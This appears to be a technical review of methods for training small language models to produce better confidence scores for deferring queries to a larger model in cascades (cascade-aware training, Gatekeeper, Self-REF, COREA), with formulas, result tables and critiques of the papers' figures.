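Training can make a small model's confidence more informative, but it can also make the model less accurate, and a cascade needs both informative confidence and accuracy. Cascade-aware training, tested in 2024, improved deferral based on normalised log-likelihood. Other methods train a different signal, such as token entropy, a pair of special tokens or a number that the model writes after its answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the operator's own task brings part of the same benefit. Trained confidence tends to be less informative on new kinds of query.

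### Cascade-aware training

Ordinary fine-tuning applies the log loss to every token of a reference answer, including tokens that the small model has little chance of learning. Wang and colleagues argue that a small model in a cascade shouldn't spend its limited capacity on these. Their loss skips every token that neither model predicts:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \log p_S(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

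Here the y_i are the tokens of the reference answer and p_S is the small model's probability. The switch α_i is 1 if y_i is the most probable next token for at least one of the two models, and 0 otherwise. For example, if neither model predicts the date in a reference answer, the loss omits the date but keeps the rest of the sentence. A second version of the loss also trains the small model to imitate the large model's probabilities on the remaining tokens.

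The loss keeps tokens that only the large model predicts, so the small model is still trained on them. The loss doesn't directly lower the small model's confidence in a wrong answer, so any improvement in the score has to come from the small model becoming more accurate and more confident on the tokens it can learn.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two PaLM 2 models from 2023, deferring by normalised log-likelihood. On SuperGLUE's classification tasks, it added about 2 points of accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning for the same computation. At equal accuracy, the paper reports a computation saving of 50% in one place and 13% in another. Both figures may describe the same result, because a fall in the deferral rate from 26% to 13%, for example, is 13 percentage points and would halve the number of calls to the large model. The gains on translation were smaller.

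Only part of the improvement came from a more accurate small model. On the reading task ReCoRD, the two training methods produced small models of equal overall accuracy, but at intermediate deferral rates the cascade-aware model got more of the answers it kept right, so its score must have ranked the answers better. On seven of the 39 FLAN tasks measured by accuracy, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, there was no clear difference between the training methods. The small model also got worse on some difficult tasks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the filter removing more tokens there.

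Keeping only the tokens that the large model predicts correctly worked nearly as well as the full method, whereas keeping only those that the small model predicts correctly made training very slow. The operator therefore needs the large model's top choice at every position of each reference answer. Wang and colleagues say that ordinary access to the large model is enough, but some commercial interfaces provide these choices only through a separate call for each token.

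The study also compared ways of combining token probabilities on a mix of queries from many tasks. The average did best, followed closely by the 0.4 quantile, and both beat the sum, the minimum and the maximum. Gupta and colleagues often found the sum better than the average, but they tested one dataset at a time. On a mix of tasks, the sum would largely separate tasks with long answers from tasks with short ones.

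### Gatekeeper

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, train the small model to be less confident when it is wrong. Their loss, Gatekeeper, follows a round of ordinary fine-tuning and treats each token according to whether the small model's top choice matches the reference:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \begin{cases} -\alpha \log p_S(y) & \text{if the top choice is right} \\ (1-\alpha)\,\big(\log V - H\big) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

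V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the small model's probabilities, using natural logarithms. The second line is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The cascade then defers the answers with the highest average entropy, so the training directly changes the signal used for deferral. Average entropy is closely related to normalised log-likelihood but not identical to it.

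The weight α balances the two goals. In tests with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, a low α separated right answers from wrong ones best but reduced the small model's accuracy, while a high α preserved accuracy but did little to improve the separation. Rabanser and colleagues describe the small model as unlearning complex queries in favour of easier ones. Prompting the small model to show low confidence when unsure did not reliably help.

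In the headline result, "deferral performance" improved sevenfold on the science questions of ARC-Easy and tenfold on ARC-Challenge. Deferral performance is the share of the area between random deferral and an ideal curve that the cascade achieves. The ideal value is 1, so the untuned model can hardly have scored above 0.14 on ARC-Easy and 0.10 on ARC-Challenge. The large multiples therefore partly reflect a very weak starting point.

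Deferral performance can also rise while the cascade gets worse. If a_S and a_L are the two models' accuracies and s is the deferral performance, the definition implies that the cascade's accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$\frac{a_S + a_L}{2} + s \cdot \frac{a_S(a_L - a_S)}{2}$$

Suppose the large model is right on 90% of queries. If the small model has 70% accuracy and a deferral performance of 0.2, the cascade's accuracy averaged over all deferral rates is 81.4%. If tuning triples the deferral performance to 0.6 but lowers the small model's accuracy to 60%, that average falls to 80.4%. An operator should therefore compare the cascade's accuracy before and after tuning, at the deferral rate it intends to use.

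Gatekeeper can also lower the small model's confidence in a good answer because its wording differs from the reference answer. If the reference is "Mary Shelley" and the small model would begin with "It was", the loss counts its first token as wrong. This matters little for multiple-choice questions but could matter for open ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly compared Gatekeeper with a single untuned baseline.

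### Confidence tokens and ordinary fine-tuning

Another approach trains the small model to express confidence through two new tokens, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) introduce this method, Self-REF, in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, an earlier paper by the lead author of *Confident or Seek Stronger*. Self-REF runs the small model on labelled questions, appends the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one, then fine-tunes the model on these labelled answers. The training skips the text of wrong answers, so the model learns to flag them without learning to repeat them. The confidence in a new answer is the confident token's probability divided by the two tokens' total probability.

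The table shows how many queries a cascade from Llama 3 8B had to defer to match Llama 3 70B's accuracy. In the first two rows, the score is the probability of the answer token for multiple-choice questions and the average token probability for GSM8K maths problems.

| Confidence signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, original model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
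| Token probability, after ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the required deferral rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, and confidence tokens reduced it further on every dataset. But the table doesn't isolate the quality of the confidence signal, because fine-tuning also makes the small model more accurate, which lowers the deferral rate needed to match the large model. The large model wasn't fine-tuned, so the small model could correct some of the large model's errors.

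Ordinary fine-tuning had a better Brier score than confidence tokens on all four datasets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). These scores are consistent with the table, because extreme confidence values can worsen the Brier score without changing the order of the queries.

Fine-tuning also improved the ranking in the tests by Xie and colleagues and in those by Mansoori and colleagues at Amazon. In the Amazon tests, the score's AUROC for generated values rose from 0.63 to 0.74.

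A specialised small model can be more accurate than the large one, which limits how much a cascade should defer. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports 92.7% accuracy for a small model released for one task and 87.5% for Gemma 4 31B. Deferring the 10% of answers with the lowest top probability raised accuracy to 93.4%. Deferring 50% lowered it to 87.7%, below the 90.1% expected from random deferral. A deferral rule learned on validation data gave no detectable improvement over deferring by top probability.

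### COREA

Average token probability is a weak signal on long reasoning, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, train the small model to state its confidence instead. In their system, COREA, the model reasons step by step, gives its answer and then writes a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning rewards it for correctness, for the right format and for an accurate number:

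$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}} - |\hat{p} - c|$$

Here c is the stated confidence and p̂ is the share of right answers among eight sampled solutions to the same question. If six of the eight are right, p̂ is 0.75, and a solution with a stated confidence of 0.8 loses 0.05 whether or not its own answer is right. The model therefore learns to estimate how often it solves a question, which is most of the information a cascade needs.

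Comparing each solution with its own result would create a different incentive. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty for stating c is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c$$

This is smallest when c is 1 for p above one half and 0 for p below it, so the reward would favour extreme values of c. Squaring the difference removes this incentive. In practice the choice mattered less than the theory suggests. The AUROC was 0.68 for the version that favours extremes and 0.72 for both COREA's reward and the squared per-answer reward.

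Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 16,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six datasets. The table compares its stated confidence with other signals.

| Training of the small model | Signal | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | stated confidence | 52.8% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correctness only | stated confidence | 66.9% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
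| Reward for correctness only | average token probability | 66.9% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Reward for correctness only | activation probe | 66.9% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| COREA | stated confidence | 67.8% | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Training with the reward for confidence made stated confidence useful without lowering this model's accuracy. Stated confidence ranked answers better than average token probability did, although the average was taken over the whole response, where predictable tokens dilute the signal. A probe reached the same AUROC without changing how the model answers.

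Zhang and colleagues report that COREA, with a 32-billion-parameter large model, cut costs by 7% to 22% while losing less than 2 points of accuracy. They deferred a question whenever the small model's confidence was below the large model's accuracy. Average token probability was almost always above that threshold, so they deferred few questions or none when they used it as the confidence score. This makes the comparison unfair, and a separate threshold for average token probability would have fixed it.

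The last column compares COREA with random routing at the same total cost. COREA's cost includes running the small model on every question. In random routing, a randomly chosen share of questions goes straight to the large model, and the rest go to the small model trained only for correctness.

| Dataset | Deferral rate | Saving | Accuracy, COREA | Accuracy, large model | Accuracy, random routing |
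|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17% | 56% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| MATH500 | 43% | 16% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 64% | 12% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepMath500 | 60% | 7% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| GPQA | 46% | 22% | 38.2% | 43.4% | 39.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 66% | 0.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |

COREA beat random routing on the three easier datasets and lost to it on the three harder ones. The small model costs about a quarter as much as the large one per question, so running it on questions it then defers uses up much of the saving. The reward for confidence also made the small model's answers longer, which raised its cost by a third to a half. A lower threshold would help. On DeepMath500, lowering it from 0.69 to 0.4 cut the cost by another 14% and lost only 0.6 points, which would put COREA slightly ahead of random routing.

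Zhang and colleagues reply that savings should grow when the large model is much bigger than the small one. Their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter small model supports this, with savings of 33% to 42%. At the same cost, random routing would have been about 2 points less accurate on DeepMath500, 7 points on the other mathematics datasets and 9 points on the rest. Part of the cascade's advantage over random routing came from deferring questions that were cheap for the large model to answer. The small model was overconfident on problems beyond its ability, and the cascade was 13 points less accurate than the large model on DeepMath500.

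### Accuracy, labels and retraining

The smallest model also lost more accuracy than the larger ones when trained with the confidence reward. The fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% accuracy with that reward and 54.0% with a reward for correctness alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the confidence-trained version in the cascade because it had come to state a confidence of 0 in most cases. That is hard to reconcile with its reported calibration error of 0.07, since a model that is right half the time and always states 0 would have an error of about 0.5. They instead used an earlier version, which was 6 to 7 points less accurate than the original model on datasets other than DeepMath500.

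All these methods need far more labelled data than setting a threshold does. Self-REF's ordinary fine-tuning baseline used about 5,000 to 10,000 training questions per dataset, and COREA needs problems whose answers a program can check. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Gatekeeper can use the large model's outputs instead of labels. The small model would then learn to be confident when it agrees with the large one. This suits a cascade when both models make the same mistake, because deferral wouldn't correct it. But the small model would also learn to give low confidence to its right answers on questions the large model gets wrong, and deferring those questions would replace right answers with wrong ones.

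Jitkrittum and colleagues prefer to leave the models unchanged, so that a cascade can reuse ones that were expensive to train. Confidence training has to be repeated for each new small model. Cascade-aware training on SuperGLUE took 6 to 9 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips. COREA's 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 80 steps on eight H200 GPUs. If its batch size of 1,024 counts questions, the model generated about 655,000 solutions during training.

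When the large model is replaced, an operator using Self-REF, COREA or Gatekeeper with labels only has to set a new threshold, because these methods don't use the large model to train the small one's confidence. Cascade-aware training depends on the large model's predictions, so replacing that model changes which tokens should count in training.

### Does trained confidence survive new kinds of query?

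COREA gives the most encouraging evidence. Its training used only mathematics problems from one collection, yet its AUROC was 0.77 on new problems from that collection, 0.81 on MATH500 and 0.78 on GSM8K. The overall AUROC of 0.72 implies a lower value, roughly 0.65, on the other three datasets, two of which are not mathematics.

On the science questions of GPQA, the small model was right 34% of the time, but the cascade kept 54% of its answers, so more than a third of the kept answers must have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy on GPQA to poorer calibration.

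Chuang and colleagues tested whether Self-REF transfers between datasets by training on the elementary science questions of OpenbookQA and deferring on MMLU. With Mistral 7B, the cascade had to defer 75% of questions to match the large model, compared with 70% after training on MMLU itself. With Llama 3 8B, the required rate rose from 39% to 70%, so the cascade again needed about half of the large-model calls that training had saved. The researchers describe the loss from transfer as slight, which is fair for Mistral but not for Llama.
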